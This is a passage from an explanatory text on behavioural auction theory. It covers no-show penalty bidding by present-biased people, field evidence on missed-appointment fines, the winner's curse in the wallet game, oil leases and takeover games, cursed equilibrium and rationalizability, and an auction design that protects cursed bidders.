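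Her gain falls as the penalty rises, so she would never choose one above the floor. Ma and colleagues show that this is true of everyone in the exponential model, so the option to choose a higher penalty, the new feature of their mechanism, has no effect in their main simulations. The improvements there come from bidding on penalties, which was already part of the contingent second-price mechanism. The same is true of further simulations with costs spread evenly over a range. Some sophisticated winners do raise their own penalties, but only when members resemble Dana, with a fixed cost and a chance of being unable to come. The results in that model follow a similar pattern.

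### Winners who never turn up

The theorem guarantees that nobody expects to lose by taking part, but naive members can be wrong about that. In one example in the paper, a naive member with β = 0.2 gains 7.5 from attending a class at a cost of 5, and she is able to attend 80 percent of the time. She bids 10 because she believes she will go whenever she can. Her only rival is unbiased and gains 20 at the same cost, but he bids only 3 because he can come just one time in six.

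The naive member wins and keeps her penalty at 3, seeing no reason to raise it. On the day, the benefit feels like 1.5 and going feels like a loss of 3.5, so she pays the 3 and stays at home. She expected to gain 1.4 but loses 3 every time. The place is never used, while a second-price auction would have given it to her rival and created welfare of 2.5. A penalty floor of 3.5 would have got her to class and left her with an average gain of 1.3. The mechanism is therefore not individually rational by true utility, and whether it helps or harms a naive member can depend on a small difference in someone else's bid.

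Partial awareness may not be enough either. Suppose Dana's β will be 0.5 but she believes it will be 0.6, and no rival wants the place. She chooses a penalty of 0.4 because she thinks it will get her to class, but she needs a penalty of 2 and never goes. The participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment recognised less than a fifth of their bias, and people like them would set their own penalties far too low. The floor could still get them to class, but it depends on how many others want the class, not on how much help they need.

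The mechanism can also reduce use when everyone predicts their behaviour correctly. Ma and colleagues describe a sophisticated member with β = 0.2 who gains 10 from each class, after costs, and can come half the time. She bids 10 and beats an unbiased rival who gains 5, can come 60 percent of the time and bids 7.5. In an ordinary auction she would have bid 0 and lost. Penalty bidding raises welfare from 3 to 5 but lowers the chance of use from 60 to 50 percent, because a member who gains a lot from a class can outbid a more reliable one. The earlier guarantee of maximum use therefore doesn't extend to people with present bias.

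### Fixed fees in practice

Ma and colleagues suggest field studies at gyms and events as a next step. Evidence on no-show penalties comes mainly from fixed fees and is not very encouraging.

The setting closest to theirs is a multi-sport subscription platform that introduced fees for no-shows and late cancellations. In *Paying the Price*, Draganska and Yegoryan (2025) estimated the effects by comparing members who paid for themselves with members whose employers subsidised them. The late-cancellation fee worked as intended, but the no-show fee did not. More members also quit, especially subsidised ones. Draganska and Yegoryan warn that losing customers may cost a company more than empty places do. The two-bid model leaves out late cancellations, since a member either attends or pays and nobody can take over her place. A studio may care more about getting places back in time for others to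 use than about making the original winner attend.

*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of fining non-attendance at public hospitals* (Blæhr, Væggemose and Søgaard, 2018) reports the best test of a fine in health care, a randomised trial at a Danish orthopaedic clinic. The trial divided 6,746 first appointments between a group that received notice of a fine of 250 kroner (34 euros) for not attending and a group that did not. Patients could cancel without charge until the appointment began. They missed about 5 percent of uncancelled appointments in each group (130 of 2,626 with the fine and 131 of 2,697 without it). The fine didn't lead more people to cancel, either. The clinic had few no-shows to begin with, so the result is weaker evidence about places where a quarter or half of patients stay away.

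Patients also paid only 27 of the 130 fines. If they had expected this, a fine of 250 kroner would have felt like one of about 52. Weak enforcement would damage penalty bidding even more, because people who don't expect to pay can bid as much as they like. If Dana had only a one-in-five chance of paying her penalty of 4, it would count as 0.8 on the day and she would stay at home. A studio that already has its members' card details would presumably collect penalties more easily than a public hospital.

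Other clinics have reported anything from almost no change in missed appointments to a large fall. Forbes, Karpov and colleagues (2025) studied the maternal-fetal medicine clinics of a medical school in Virginia in *Impact of Patient‐Directed Financial Penalties on Appointment Non‐Adherence Rates*. They found that patients missed 11.1 percent of appointments before a penalty and 10.6 percent afterwards. The penalty began in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so the difference between the two rates is hard to interpret.

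*To charge or not to charge* (Leibner, Brammli-Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews two older studies with more favourable results. In one, missed appointments at a mental health clinic fell from 20.1 to 9.27 percent after a 30-dollar fine, but the patients were regulars who had already missed more than two appointments, and people picked for a bad record often improve somewhat without a fine. The other study found a 14 percent reduction that was not statistically significant. Neither examined whether a larger fine would work better. Norway has charged for missed outpatient visits at public hospitals since 2001, according to the University of Oslo, and its fee can reach 1,500 kroner, about four times the Danish fine in euros.

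The Israeli government wanted to let health plans collect a patient's usual co-payment at booking and keep it if the patient failed to appear. Leibner and colleagues, who wrote their review because of this proposal, expected it to have little effect on attendance. A patient who comes pays the same as one who stays away, so on the day of the appointment the payment gives no reason to come, just as the price of a booking gives Dana no reason to attend her class. It could at most encourage patients to cancel in time to get a refund.

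None of these fees tests the main idea behind penalty bidding, that who gets a place should depend partly on the size of the penalty each person accepts. The Danish trial, for instance, fined people who already had appointments, so it could show whether a fine changes behaviour but not whether bids would identify reliable people. The two-bid model also assumes that no-shows are deliberate. Someone who has forgotten her appointment doesn't weigh the penalty, so a reminder may help her more than a larger fine.

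Leibner and colleagues point out that a fixed fine is harder on people with low incomes, and that tying it to income would be cumbersome. Bidding could make this unfairness worse. The model measures every benefit and cost in money, so a high bid always reflects a large gain or a dependable schedule. In a real gym, a rich member might also bid high because they don't mind paying the penalty, and a single parent with an unpredictable job might rarely get a place.

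## The wallet game: bidders who ignore what winning reveals

Bidders have interdependent values when an item's worth to one bidder depends on the others' private information. For example, each company bidding for an oil field has its own survey, and would change its estimate of how much oil is there if it could read its rivals' surveys. A place in an exercise class, by contrast, is worth the same to a member whatever the other members know. Economists call a bidder's private information, such as a survey result, her signal.

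Winning such an auction is usually bad news about the item, because it means everyone else bid less. When bidders lose money by ignoring this, economists call it the winner's curse.

### Two wallets

The standard illustration is the wallet game, which the economist Paul Klemperer introduced in 1998. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between 0 and 100 dollars, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only what is in their own wallet. An auctioneer sells both wallets together in a second-price auction.

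Alice has 30 dollars in her wallet. Bob's wallet holds 50 on average, so she bids 80 for the contents of both. If Bob reasons the same way, he bids 50 more than he has, and Alice wins only if he has less than 30. In those cases he has 15 on average, so the two wallets together contain 45. She pays his bid, which averages 65, so she loses 20 dollars on average when she wins.

She loses 20 dollars every time she wins, because if Bob has y dollars, she gets 30 + y and pays 50 + y. A bidder with x dollars gains x − 50 from winning, so this way of bidding loses money for anyone with less than 50 dollars and makes money for anyone with more.

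### The equilibrium bid

Alice can find a better bid by working out what the wallets would contain if she and Bob tied. If both use the same rule and bid more when they have more, a tie means that Bob also has 30, so the wallets contain 60. She should bid 60, and in general each bidder should bid twice what they have.

Avery and Kagel (1997) show in *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs* that when both bidders bid twice their own amount, neither regrets the result, even after learning what the other had. Suppose Alice has 30 dollars. If Bob has 20, he bids 40, and Alice pays 40 for 50 dollars. If he has 40, he bids 80, and she could have won only by paying 80 for 70 dollars. Each bidder gains an average of 16.67 dollars per auction, counting auctions they lose. If both instead bid their own amount plus 50, each gains only half as much.

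Doubling is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. Suppose Bob bids 50 dollars more than he has. Alice, who has 30 dollars, would then lose 20 dollars whenever she won the auction, so she should bid less than 50 to ensure she never wins. Doubling her 30 dollars to bid 60 would still win when Bob has less than 10. Her best bid therefore depends on how Bob bids, unlike Ann's best bid for the painting.

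There are also lopsided equilibria, such as one in which Alice bids three times what she has and Bob bids one and a half times what he has. Her high bids make winning risky for him, so he bids cautiously, which lets her win at a low price. If everyone knows that the wallets are worth even a cent more to Alice, the only equilibria left are those in which one bidder always wins. If either could win, there would be amounts at which they bid the same. Since the wallets are worth more to Alice, either she would want to raise her bid there or Bob would want to lower his. Avery and Kagel set aside the equilibria in which Alice always loses, because those require implausible bids, and so predict that she wins every auction.

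### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin define the mistake for any game in which players have private information and the same actions are open to them whatever they know. Take one player, and let s stand for the signals of all the others and a for their actions. Given her own signal, she thinks the others have signals s with probability p(s). Players with those signals take actions a with probability σ(a | s). On average, then, the others take actions a with probability

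σ̄(a) = Σₛ p(s)·σ(a | s)

A player with cursedness χ believes that others with signals s take actions a with probability

χ·σ̄(a) + (1 − χ)·σ(a | s)

If χ is 0, her belief is correct. If χ is 1, she believes that the others act the same way whatever they know. For any χ, her belief averages to σ̄(a) over all signals, so she correctly predicts how often the others take each action. In a χ-cursed equilibrium, every player chooses an action that maximises her expected payoff given this belief.

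Eyster and Rabin illustrate the definition with a used car, adapting a model by George Akerlof. The price is 1,000 dollars. Half of all cars are worthless, and the other half are worth 2,000 to the seller and 3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which kind he has and agrees to sell only if the car is worthless, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer knows that half of all sellers agree, but thinks their decision is unrelated to the car's quality. She therefore expects the car to be worth 1,500 on average, and buys it. A buyer cursed to degree χ expects it to be worth 1,500χ and buys if χ is above 2/3.

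### The cursed valuation

The same behaviour has a simpler description. Let u(a, s) be the player's payoff from one of her own actions, and let ū(a) be that payoff averaged over the others' possible signals. Her perceived expected payoff is

Σₛ p(s) Σₐ [χ·σ̄(a) + (1 − χ)·σ(a | s)]·u(a, s)

Since σ̄(a) does not depend on s, the part with χ depends only on the average payoff ū(a). Rearranging gives

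Σₛ p(s) Σₐ σ(a | s)·[χ·ū(a) + (1 − χ)·u(a, s)]

This is the expected payoff of someone who understands the others' behaviour perfectly but has a different payoff, the one in square brackets. A cursed equilibrium is therefore an ordinary equilibrium of a game with altered payoffs. In an auction, the price depends only on the bids, so the only thing that changes is what the item seems to be worth. If v is its true worth, a cursed bidder acts as if it were worth

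(1 − χ)·v + χ·E[v | her own signal]

where E means the average over what the others might know. This is her cursed valuation. It allows a designer to analyse cursed bidders with the ordinary tools of auction theory.

In the wallet game, the cursed valuation is x + (1 − χ)y + 50χ for a bidder with x dollars whose rival has y. The tie argument works as before. Setting y equal to x gives the equilibrium bid

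(2 − χ)x + 50χ

The table shows the bids for three values of χ, along with the average gain or loss from winning against a rival with the same χ. The middle value, 0.63, is Eyster and Rabin's estimate for experienced bidders in a laboratory version of the game.

| Own wallet | χ = 0 | χ = 0.63 | χ = 1 |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 10 | bids 20, gains 5 | bids 45.20, loses 23.35 | bids 60, loses 40 |
| 30 | bids 60, gains 15 | bids 72.60, loses 7.05 | bids 80, loses 20 |
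| 50 | bids 100, gains 25 | bids 100, gains 9.25 | bids 100, breaks even |
| 80 | bids 160, gains 40 | bids 141.10, gains 33.70 | bids 130, gains 30 |

Cursed bidders with little money in their wallets bid too much because they overlook that the rivals they beat have even less. Those with more than 50 bid less than in the rational equilibrium because they also overlook that a rival who bids high has a lot of money.

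Cursedness can even lower every bid. Suppose the prize is the smaller of the two amounts. A rational bidder with 80 dollars bids 80, because the prize would be 80 if the two bidders tied. A fully cursed bidder bids the average prize given her own 80, which is 48.

The cursed valuation also explains why the mistake is harmless with private values. The painting was worth 90 dollars to Ann whatever the others knew, so her cursed valuation is 90 for every χ. With private values, the mistake is harmless in first-price auctions too, because a cursed bidder correctly predicts how often each rival bid will occur and needs to know nothing else about her rivals.

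### More bidders, larger losses

In the two-wallet game, even fully cursed bidders make money on average, because the gains of those with full wallets outweigh the losses of the others. Suppose instead that the auctioneer takes N participants' wallets, containing 50N dollars on average, and sells them together. Fully cursed bidders each bid their own amount plus 50 for every other wallet, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. With three wallets, that price is 150 on average and the winner breaks even. With four, the winner pays an average of 210 for wallets containing an average of 200, and with ten the average loss is almost 32 dollars.

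Eyster and Rabin prove that, under a symmetry condition that most laboratory auctions satisfy, cursed bidders lose money on average only if there are at least four of them. They also prove that any degree of cursedness leads to losses when there are enough bidders and the price rational bidders would pay approaches the item's worth. With χ = 0.63, the winner gains about 1 dollar when there are four wallets but loses about 4 dollars when there are five. This fits a review of the experiments by the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin, which found average losses only with five or more bidders. The model produces this pattern without assuming, as some researchers had suspected, that people think differently in larger auctions.

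### Oil leases and jars of coins

Three engineers at the oil company Arco, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described the winner's curse in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had once won every tract it bid on in a sale of drilling leases. This strained its budget for a couple of years, and the company wanted to avoid a repeat. The engineers argued that winning bids across the industry were too high to leave a decent profit.

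Suppose a tract is worth 10 million dollars and five companies estimate its value at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 million. The estimates are right on average, but the winner is probably the company that estimated 14. A company can therefore have excellent geologists and still overpay for most of what it buys. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, quote the engineers' warning that a company bidding what it thinks a parcel is worth "will, in the long run, be taken for a cleaning". *On Competitive Bidding* supports this reasoning with a formal model and extends it well beyond oil.

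Later evidence from oil leases is suggestive but not decisive. Eyster and Rabin discuss a 1987 study by Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau, who compared winning bids with what the tracts eventually produced. Companies made money on average, but lost it in auctions with seven or more bidders. Thirteen of the eighteen companies would have earned more if they had cut all their bids by a fixed percentage. Many of them fell short of their best possible profits by hundreds of millions of dollars.

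A year later, Hendricks and Porter looked at auctions in which some companies already owned a neighbouring tract and so presumably knew more. Companies without such a tract lost an average of 2.69 million dollars when no neighbour bid against them, and gained 0.78 million when one did. Overall they lost an average of 0.42 million, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small gain. Rational bidders with no private information would also roughly break even. Eyster and Rabin argue that these companies should have made a profit, because they had costs and probably some private information.

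In a laboratory, researchers can know what the item is worth. In a 1983 experiment, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins to students, each jar containing 8 dollars. The students' average guess was 5.13 dollars, but the average winning bid was 10.01 dollars because the winners were the people with the highest guesses.

### The wallet game in the laboratory

Avery and Kagel tested a version of the wallet game in which each of two bidders drew an amount between 1 and 4 dollars and the prize was the sum. Most participants were economics undergraduates. The researchers paired them anonymously and re-paired them after each auction. After practice rounds, 23 inexperienced participants each took part in 18 auctions, and 14 of them returned for a session of 24 more. A rational bidder who drew x would bid 2x, and a fully cursed one would bid x + 2.5.

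| | Rational equilibrium | Fully cursed | Inexperienced | Experienced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical bid with signal x | 2x | x + 2.50 | 1.13x + 2.64 | 1.34x + 1.99 |
| Average price | $4.00 | $4.50 | $4.62 | $4.63 |
| Average profit per bidder | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.23 |
| Auctions in which the winner lost money | 0% | 25% | 39.8% | 29.2% |

Inexperienced participants' bids were statistically indistinguishable from fully cursed bids and far from rational ones. Experience moved people only slightly towards the equilibrium. Even experienced winners lost 36 cents on average when their own signal was 2.50 or less, and gained 73 cents when it was higher. The wallet table shows the same pattern.

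Eyster and Rabin estimated χ by calculating the best bid at each possible value, given how the other participants had actually bid, and finding the value that came closest to the observed bids. For experienced participants it was 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.67. Only three of the fourteen had individual estimates compatible with zero. For inexperienced participants the best value was 1.48, which is outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Some of them bid more than the prize could be worth given their own signal, which no degree of cursedness explains. Cursedness also can't explain the average price of more than 4.50 in both groups. It accounts well for how bids vary with the signal, but participants also overbid for other reasons.

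The design rules out several rival explanations. Participants could not be overconfident about their information, because each knew their own half of the prize exactly. Risk aversion doesn't matter in the rational equilibrium, because the winner never loses money. Mistaken beliefs about how the amounts are distributed wouldn't matter either, because the rule of bidding 2x is the same for any distribution. Eyster and Rabin concede that people might simply prefer bids near the middle of the range, which would raise low bids and lower high ones. But in many other experiments, where rational bidders would reduce their bids by a constant amount, participants bid too much whatever their signal.

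In *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, Turocy and Cason (2015) varied how much each bidder's value depended on the other's signal, from private values to the full wallet game, while keeping the rational bid for each signal the same. Cursed bidders with low signals would bid more as this dependence increased. Participants' bids did change, which gives cursed equilibrium some support.

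Avery and Kagel also ran auctions in which one of the two bidders would receive an extra dollar for winning, and both knew which one. In the equilibrium they tested, this bidder wins every time. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, calculate that with fully cursed bidders she would win about 78 percent of the time. In the experiment, she won 62 percent of auctions between inexperienced participants and 71 percent between experienced ones.

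Professional experience doesn't reliably protect bidders from the winner's curse. Cohen and Li cite an experiment in which managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts in their work, did no better than students. Charness and Levin mention a study of people who avoided the curse in roles they knew well but often didn't in unfamiliar ones. These people may have learned rules of thumb that suit their trade without understanding why the rules work.

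### Buying a company from someone who knows its worth

The winner's curse can also arise outside auctions. In a game that Samuelson and Bazerman designed, a company is worth some amount between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every amount equally likely, and 50% more than that to a buyer. Only the owner knows the amount. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the company is worth to him.

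An offer of 60 buys only companies worth between 0 and 60 to the owner. These are worth 30 to him on average and 45 to the buyer, so she loses 15 on average. For any offer b up to 100, she loses an average of b/4 when the owner accepts, so her best offer is zero. A fully cursed buyer correctly expects the owner to accept with probability b/100, but thinks the company is worth 75 to her on average whether he accepts or not. She therefore maximises (b/100)(75 − b) and offers 37.5.

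Most people offer between 50 and 75, which is more than even full cursedness explains. Practice hardly helps. In an experiment where participants played twenty times and learned their results after each round, average offers fell only from 57 to 55.

Charles Holt and Roger Sherman ran a cleverer test in 1994, varying the range of possible values so that cursed buyers would sometimes offer too little. A computer played the owner.

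| Company's worth to the owner | Rational offer | Fully cursed offer | Average actual offer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

A higher offer is more likely to succeed and attracts better companies. Cursed buyers overlook the second effect, so they offer too little when the range of company values is narrow and even the worst company is worth buying. Participants erred in the predicted direction in both cases where cursed and rational offers differ, and their offers were close to the prediction where the two coincide. A general taste for winning, or for high offers, would not produce this pattern.

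### Is the mistake about other people?

Eyster and Rabin describe a cursed player as someone with a false belief about how others use their information. Charness and Levin tested whether overbidding depends on such a belief by removing the owner from the takeover game. Participants chose a bid and then turned over one of 100 cards. If the bid was at least the number on the card, they received one and a half times that number and paid their bid. Participants still overbid, even though there was no other player whose behaviour they could misunderstand.

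Some participants had an even simpler task, with only two possible values. In one version these were 20 and 119, equally likely. Bidding 20 wins only the low card, for an average gain of 5. Bidding 119 wins either card, for an average loss of 14.75. Even a fully cursed player would not bid 119, because that bid always wins, so winning carries no information for her to overlook. Many people still bid too high in these two-value tasks. When Charness and Levin presented the task as a choice between lotteries, with the consequences already worked out, about 80 percent chose correctly. They concluded that people have trouble with contingent reasoning, which here means working out in advance what would be true if their bid won.

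Other experiments have people bid against a computer that uses their own earlier bids. In 2010, Asen Ivanov, Dan Levin and Muriel Niederle reported that people overbid about as much against this computer as against other people. Since these bidders should know how the computer's bids depend on its signals, the result is evidence against the explanation that people overbid because they hold false beliefs about their rivals. Cohen and Li cite a 2025 experiment with the same kind of opponent that also found evidence against this explanation. Koch and Penczynski found that very few participants in common-value auctions base their bids on beliefs about their rivals at all. They concluded that a realistic model must allow both for incorrect beliefs and for mistakes in drawing conclusions from beliefs.

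These findings cast more doubt on the explanation behind cursed equilibrium than on its formula. A bidder who understands her rivals perfectly but forgets that their signals affect her own payoff has the same cursed valuation, and Cohen and Li prefer this interpretation. A designer of a sealed-bid auction can use the formula under either interpretation. But the cards with two values show that people also make contingent-reasoning errors that the formula doesn't cover. The success of the lotteries suggests that how a designer presents the choice can matter as much as the rules.

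### Games with several stages

Eyster and Rabin also point out a flaw in their definition. Suppose Carol sees what Bob does but not what he knows. If Bob's knowledge is a signal he received at the start, a cursed Carol underestimates how much it affects his action. But if he learned it by watching an earlier move by Alice that Carol couldn't see, then under the definition Carol understands its effect perfectly. There is no psychological reason for this difference, and an economist could change the model's prediction just by describing the same situation differently.

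Bidders might find it easier to infer something about their rivals' signals when they watch those rivals drop out of an auction than when they have to imagine it. The original model ignores this possibility.

*Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the idea to games with several stages. At each stage, players choose what is best from that point on, given what they have seen so far and their own cursed beliefs. Cohen and Li have developed a separate extension, sequential cursed equilibrium, and think it plausible that people are less cursed about events they have observed than about hypothetical ones.

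### Cursed players who don't know how others behave

Cursed equilibrium assumes that people know exactly how often others make each bid. Eyster and Rabin suggested that newcomers to a market might learn this from the record of past bids, without ever learning what the bidders knew or what the items turned out to be worth. That would explain full cursedness, but they doubted that a similar story could justify a χ between 0 and 1. Miettinen (2009) later showed in *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* that partial cursedness corresponds to a case of another model, in which people group situations together and know only the average behaviour in each group.

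Cohen and Li object that a bidder with enough experience to know the distribution of bids should also have noticed her own losses. Ignoring what winning reveals is most common among beginners, who are the least likely to know how others bid. In September 2026, Cohen and Li therefore proposed cursed rationalizability, which keeps this mistake but does not assume equilibrium.

A player guesses how the others' actions depend on their signals, then chooses the action that would be best if those actions were unrelated to the facts that determine her payoff. Cohen and Li delete every action that no guess could justify in this way. They repeat this, allowing only guesses in which the others use the remaining actions, until there is nothing left to delete.

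One of their examples could describe a café owner who is thinking of opening next to a planned supermarket. The area is good with probability 3/4. The supermarket chain knows whether the area is good and will open only if it is. The café gains 1 if the supermarket opens. Without the supermarket, it loses 1 in a good area and 5 in a bad one. A rational owner realizes that the supermarket will stay away only if the area is bad, so opening is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2, and she doesn't open. A cursed owner also expects the supermarket to open with probability 3/4, but she thinks that if it doesn't, the area still has a 3/4 chance of being good, so she would lose only 2 on average. Opening then seems worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4, so she opens. She can make this mistake without any experience of similar cases, as long as she understands what the chain wants.

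In the takeover game, the procedure at first deletes nothing, because a buyer who expects the owner to reject every offer has no reason to prefer one offer to another. Cohen and Li therefore require players in the first round to give some probability to everything the others could do. The owner then has an obvious best policy, which the buyer can work out. In Holt and Sherman's three cases, this gives exactly the rational and fully cursed offers in the table above. In Avery and Kagel's auctions, the method also gives the fully cursed bid of x + 2.50, because a fully cursed bidder treats the prize as having a private value and does not need to predict her rival's bids. These experiments are therefore evidence of the mistake even if participants had no idea how others would behave. They cannot show which of the two theories is right, because both make the same predictions.

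The two theories sometimes disagree. Cohen and Li construct a betting game in which cursed equilibrium allows no bets, whatever the value of χ, but cursed rationalizability allows them if χ is at least 1/2. The bets depend on guesses that could not all be correct at once.

They also re-examine a betting experiment by Ylva Søvik in which both theories can explain bets that careful reasoning rules out. The experiment has four equally likely states. The bet takes place only if both players accept, and otherwise each receives 1.

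| State | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First player's result | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |
| Second player's result | −32 | 28 | −20 | 16 |

The first player learns only whether the state is one of A and B or one of C and D. The second can recognise A and D but cannot tell B from C. The bet's average payoff looks good to both players, except to the second player in state A. She refuses it there, so when the first player knows the state is A or B, he can get the bet only in B, where he loses 28. He should therefore refuse. When the second player knows the state is B or C, she can then get the bet only in C, where she loses 20, so she should refuse too. When the first player knows the state is C or D, he can then get the bet only in D, where he loses 16, so he should refuse again.

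A substantial share of participants bet anyway, as cursed players would. But cursed rationalizability predicts a single choice for these players only if χ is at least 7/8. Below that, it allows both betting and refusing for everyone except the second player in states A and D. Experienced bidders in the wallet experiment had an estimated χ of only 0.63.

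## An auction in which cursed bidders cannot lose money

Economists have mostly used the cursed valuation to predict how well bidders will do in existing auctions. In *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents*, Chen and colleagues use it to design an auction in which no bidder ever pays more than the item is truly worth to her.

Protecting bidders in this way usually lowers the seller's revenue. A government that sells spectrum or drilling leases every few years may accept the loss, because it needs bidders to stay solvent and come back. Someone who sells once and doesn't care what happens to the buyer has little reason to accept it.

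### Honest reports from bidders who misjudge the item

Bidders in this auction report their signals instead of naming a price. In the wallet game, Alice and Bob each report how much is in their wallet, and the auctioneer uses both reports to determine who wins and what each pays. The seller must know how the signals determine the item's worth, how the signals are distributed, and the value of χ, which is the same for every bidder.

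Let s stand for everyone's signals and s₋ for the signals of everyone except one bidder. Let x be 1 if that bidder wins and 0 if she doesn't, let p be her payment, and let w(s) be her cursed valuation. The auction is cursed ex-post incentive compatible if, for all signals s and every false report b,

x(s)·w(s) − p(s) ≥ x(b, s₋)·w(s) − p(b, s₋)

The usual definition for unbiased bidders uses the item's true worth instead of w(s). The condition must hold for every combination of the others' signals, not just on average, so a bidder who learned the others' reports would have no reason to change her own, provided she kept making the same mistake about what they mean.

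This is weaker than a dominant strategy because it assumes the others report honestly. If Bob misstates what is in his wallet, the auctioneer miscalculates the total in both wallets, and honesty may no longer be best for Alice. Chen and colleagues note that with interdependent values, no auction can give everyone a dominant strategy and still guarantee good results.

A bidder who wins with one signal must also win with any higher signal, since a higher signal makes the item look more valuable to her. If the auctioneer doesn't randomise, each bidder therefore faces a threshold that depends on the others' reports, and she wins if her signal is above it. Chen and colleagues also require the auction to be anonymous, meaning that swapping two bidders' signals swaps their results.

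Under these rules, only the bidder with the highest signal can win. Suppose Alice won with 30 dollars in her wallet when Bob had 50. If they swapped wallets, Bob would win. In either case, the winner must still win if their amount rises to 50. But then both wallets hold 50 dollars in both cases, so Alice and Bob would both have to win the same auction, and only one person can.

### Paying the loser

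Protecting a cursed winner is harder than capping the price. Suppose Alice has 10 dollars in her wallet, both bidders are fully cursed, and the auctioneer wants to sell to Bob if he has more than 10. If Bob has only a cent more than Alice, the wallets contain about 20 dollars, so the auctioneer can't charge him more than that without making him lose money. The price also can't rise with Bob's own report, because he would then report just enough to win. The price is therefore 20 dollars however much Bob has.

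But Bob thinks Alice's wallet contains 50 dollars on average, whatever she reports. If his own wallet were empty, he would expect to gain 30 dollars by claiming to have more than 10 and paying 20, but he would actually lose 10. To get him to report honestly, the auctioneer has to pay him 40 dollars when he loses the auction. Winning then leaves him with 60 dollars less in cash than losing, which is what he would think the two wallets contained if he had exactly 10, so he prefers to win only if he has more than 10.

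The general formula works the same way. Let t be a bidder's threshold, v(t) what the item would truly be worth to her if her signal were exactly t, and w(t) what she would then think it was worth.

- If she wins, she pays v(t) or w(t), whichever is smaller.
- If she loses, she receives w(t) − v(t) when that is positive, and nothing otherwise.

To keep bidders honest, the payments for winning and losing must differ by w(t), so the seller can only choose an amount to add to both or subtract from both. The bidder most at risk of overpaying is one who barely wins, because the item is worth less to her than to other winners, so the seller must subtract just enough to protect her. Chen and colleagues prove that, with the same thresholds, no other payments earn the seller more while keeping bidders honest and protecting them from losses.

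Cursed bidders are also willing to take part. A bidder who reports a signal of zero never wins and never pays, and she expects to do at least as well by reporting her true signal.

When the auctioneer always sells to the bidder with more money, each bidder's threshold is the amount in the other's wallet. The table shows some results for fully cursed bidders.

| Winner has | Loser has | Winner pays | Loser receives | Seller's revenue |
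|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 | $0 | $0 | $40 | −$40 |
| $30 | $20 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| $90 | $30 | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| $90 | $70 | $120 | $0 | $120 |

In the first row, the winner's threshold is zero. Someone with an empty wallet would get nothing by winning, so the winner pays nothing for the 10 dollars. In the last row, the loser has more than the average of 50, so the winner underestimates how much the wallets contain. At her threshold of 70, they would contain 140 dollars, but she would expect 120. She pays 120 and receives 160.

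The seller loses money when the winner's amount plus twice the loser's is less than 50 dollars, which happens in one auction in twelve. Average revenue is still 58.33 dollars, so someone who sold many pairs of wallets would make money overall.

But paying losers creates other problems. The auction guarantees only that a bidder can't gain by lying alone. If Alice and Bob agree to report empty wallets, each receives 50 dollars. Outside the model, people with no interest in the item might also turn up for the money.

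### Why revenue falls as bidders become more cursed

Cursedness raises average revenue in an ordinary second-price auction of two wallets, but lowers it when the seller has to protect bidders from losing money. If the thresholds stay fixed while χ rises, no payment to the seller increases. A winner who would have overestimated the item at her threshold pays its true worth there, which doesn't depend on χ. A winner who would have underestimated it pays her perceived worth there, which falls. Losers who receive a transfer receive a larger one.

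Adjusting the thresholds doesn't reverse the result, because the seller would earn at least as much by using the thresholds that are best for more cursed bidders on less cursed ones.

Chen and colleagues also work out which thresholds earn the most. Let F(t) be the probability that a bidder's signal is at or below t, given the others' signals. With threshold t, the seller can expect to earn from her

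min(v(t), w(t)) − w(t)·F(t)

The seller picks the t that maximises this amount, among values no lower than the highest signal of the others. If every such t gives a negative amount, the seller never sells to her. Only the bidder with the highest signal can win, so the seller can choose each bidder's threshold separately without promising the item to two people.

Suppose Alice has 10 dollars and Bob is fully cursed. A threshold of 10 earns an average of 20 − 60 × 0.1 = 14 dollars from Bob. A threshold of 25 earns 35 − 75 × 0.25 = 16.25, the maximum. In general, Bob's best threshold is 25 or the amount Alice has, whichever is higher.

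The following averages are for two wallets that together contain 100 dollars on average.

| Bidders | Revenue if the higher amount always wins | Revenue with the best thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unbiased | $66.67 | $72.22 |
| Fully cursed and protected | $58.33 | $59.38 |
| Fully cursed and unprotected | $83.33 | $84.38 |

Protecting fully cursed bidders thus costs the seller about 25 dollars per auction. The best thresholds can also have the strange result that the seller keeps the wallets and still pays the bidders. If the wallets contain 10 dollars and nothing, neither bidder reaches the threshold of 25, and the seller pays them 50 and 40 dollars. These payments are unavoidable because a bidder's transfer can't depend on her own report, but the seller earns enough from higher thresholds in other cases to make up for them.

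### A deficit larger than the item's worth

With many bidders, the transfers can exceed everything the seller collects. Chen and colleagues give an example with n fully cursed bidders whose signals are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The item is worth to each bidder their own signal plus half the sum of the others' signals, and the bidder with the highest signal always gets it.

Each bidder expects the others' signals to add up to (n − 1)/2. If they add up to less, she overestimates the item by half the shortfall, and the seller owes her that amount whether she wins or loses. A sum of n independent signals typically differs from its average by an amount that grows as √n, and it falls below that average about half the time. The average transfer per bidder therefore grows as √n, and the total for all n bidders grows as n√n, faster than the item's worth, which grows as n.

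The seller makes a profit on average with 10 bidders but loses money with about 25 or more. With 100 bidders, the winner's price before transfers averages almost 26, while the transfers add up to about 57. The seller therefore loses about 32 on average, which is more than the item is worth to the winner. Holding many such auctions would help with two wallets, but not here, because the seller loses money on average.

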